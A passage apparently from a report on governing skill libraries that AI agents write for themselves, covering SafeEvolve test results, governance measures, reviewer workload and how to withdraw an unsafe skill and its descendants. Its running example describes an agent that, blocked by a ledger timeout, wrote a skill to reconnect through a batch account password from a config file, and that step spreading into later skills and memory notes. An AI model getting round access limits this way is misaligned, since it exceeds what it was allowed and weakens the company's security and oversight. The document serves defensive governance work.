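|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeEvolve | 13 | 6 | 61 |
| Without the deleter | 12 | 11 | 67 |
| Without marks for harmful use | 10 | 6 | 48 |
| Without safety retirement | 26 | 8 | 91 |

Marks did not affect harm in the new sessions, but during the learning phase, harm on benign tasks rose from 4.4% to 8.2% without them.

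Retirement worked as intended, since agents never reloaded any of the 169 skills that reached the limit of two marks. Without retirement, they reloaded 144 of 150. But retirement also seems to account for most of the lost work. The version without it did as little harm as SafeEvolve-UP and completed 13 more requests, although its agents loaded unsafe skills more often. One likely reason for the lost work is that a harmful task counts against every skill the agent loaded, including those that didn't contribute to the harm. A company could use the marks to send a skill to a reviewer instead of retiring it automatically.

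SafeEvolve also helps less when the request itself is harmful. With it, agents still completed 66.0% of malicious tasks, down from 70.4%. Its marks depend on something recognising harm after each task. In the accounts department, nobody would report a reconciliation that came out right, so the invoice skill might never receive a mark.

### Eight measures and their evidence

SafeEvolve covers only part of what a company needs. Li lists eight governance measures for libraries that change over time, but doesn't match each one to a test. The table pairs the measures with the nearest evidence the survey cites.

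| Measure | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| Scan skills before admission | Tested on public skills, with the error rates given above |
| Watch for misleading descriptions in registries | Researchers have measured attacks, not this defence |
| List each skill's dependencies, permissions and network addresses | No direct test |
| Decide at each use whether the skill suits the request | Tested; a score that used the request and context beat either a static check or context alone |
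| Contain files, network access and program output during a run | Leaks measured in 520 of 17,022 skills; fixes only partial |
| Log every addition, edit, merger, split and removal | Designs only |
| Require a policy or specialist review before release | Early test on 75 medical research skills; the automated audit agreed only modestly with experts |
| Govern marketplaces, including ownership and takedowns | 93.6% of 157 confirmed malicious skills removed after researchers reported them |

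Registry and marketplace measures matter least for self-written skills that nobody has published. The change log matters most for withdrawal because it can show which skills came from a bad one, but it is among the least tested measures. Most of the other evidence comes from public skills, so a company can't assume the same error rates apply to skills its own agents wrote.

### How much reviewer time this takes

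A full audit might take 90 minutes: 30 for the file and trace, 15 for accounts and data, 30 for the sandbox runs, and 15 for questions and the record. These times are assumptions, and building the mock ledger could take a day the first time.

The tiered scheme in the earlier example left people 100 skills a week to read. Suppose 15 of those need a full audit:

```
first reading:  100 skills x 10 minutes = 16.7 hours
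full audits:     15 skills x 90 minutes = 22.5 hours
total per week:                          39.2 hours
```

That is about one full-time reviewer. If 30 skills need a full audit, the total rises to about 62 hours, so the number of full audits affects the workload more than reading speed does. The company can reduce that number by limiting what agents can reach, which moves their skills into lower tiers. Agents could also write fewer skills, and little would be lost if many are never used.

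### What remains after the file is gone

Suppose nobody finds the invoice skill until November, after the agent has followed it at two more month-ends. A manager deletes the folder. Several things may still be there:

- **Copies.** Another machine, a repository branch or a backup may have the same file. If two skills share a name, deleting one can bring the other into use.
- **Running sessions.** An agent that loaded the skill this morning still has the text in its context.
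- **Descendants.** Another skill may include the reconnection step.
- **Memories.** A note may record that the batch account works.
- **Scheduled jobs.** A job may run a saved script that does the same thing, without loading the skill.
- **Credentials and approvals.** The password still works, and an earlier "don't ask again" may still be in force.

The order of withdrawal matters, because some steps protect the company while it is still searching:

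1. Cut off the access. IT changes the batch password, gives the new one to the programs that need it and stops the agent from reading the file where it is stored. This blocks that route for every copy and descendant, including those nobody has found.
2. Pause the agent's scheduled jobs and automatic skill writing, so that nothing merges, edits or archives the skill during the search.
3. Save the file, its earlier versions, the traces and the logs.
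4. Quarantine every copy and end any session that has loaded one.
5. Trace the descendants, including memory notes and scripts.
6. Narrow or remove them, cancel old approvals, and restore any skill that the agent altered.
7. Repeat the sandbox task with learning switched off, then switch learning on and test again over several updates.
8. Mark the hash as withdrawn in the register, tell the owners, and review the work that the agent did with the skill.

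Quarantine comes before deletion because other skills may rely on the one being withdrawn. Li warns that in libraries that link skills together, removing one can break its descendants. If the accounts team's month-end routine stops working during quarantine, the company can restore the parts that the routine needs and leave out step 3.

### Finding and repairing descendants

By November, the invoice skill might have produced this family:

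```
reconcile-invoices (August)
|-- supplier-statements (September): has the same reconnection step
|   `-- month-end-close (October): a merger of two skills
`-- memory note (September): "the batch account works"
```

To find the descendants of "reconcile-invoices", the company can start from the logs and list everything an agent wrote in a session where it had loaded that skill. It then repeats this for each item on the list and adds any mergers the harness recorded. The list will include some harmless items, and it will miss anything that a person copied by hand or that the logs don't cover. A search for the original hash would find none of the three descendants, and a search for `config/batch.env` would find any skill that still names the file but not the memory note.

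Rolling a descendant back by one version may not help, since the previous version may also contain the step. The company should go back to the last version in the approved register, or cut the step from the current version and audit the result. Some systems also train the model on the contents of its skills. Li points out that content can't be removed from a model's weights as precisely as from a library, so the company might have to return to an earlier model.

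Research offers little help here. Chen, Feng and colleagues found that studies concentrate on what enters an agent's store, what the agent later retrieves and how to contain the damage locally. There is little evidence on repairing descendants or on testing an agent after it resumes learning. They also point out that proof of recovery must cover the relevant places where the influence could become active again, while one successful path is enough to prove an attack.

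SafeEvolve's retirement test has the same gap, because it tracked the retired skills themselves and did not establish whether another skill had kept the unsafe step. The new-session tests also ran without further updates. As candidates for future work, Li suggests using a detailed log to undo changes, or using cryptography to tie each skill to the trace that justified it.

Until better evidence exists, the most useful test is to recreate the original problem after the agent resumes learning. The ledger still times out, so the agent has the same reason to look for another route as it did in August. If it writes a new version of step 3 that uses a different account, the company has removed the skill but not its cause. IT could fix the timeout, or the accounts manager could approve a step in which the agent waits an hour and retries.
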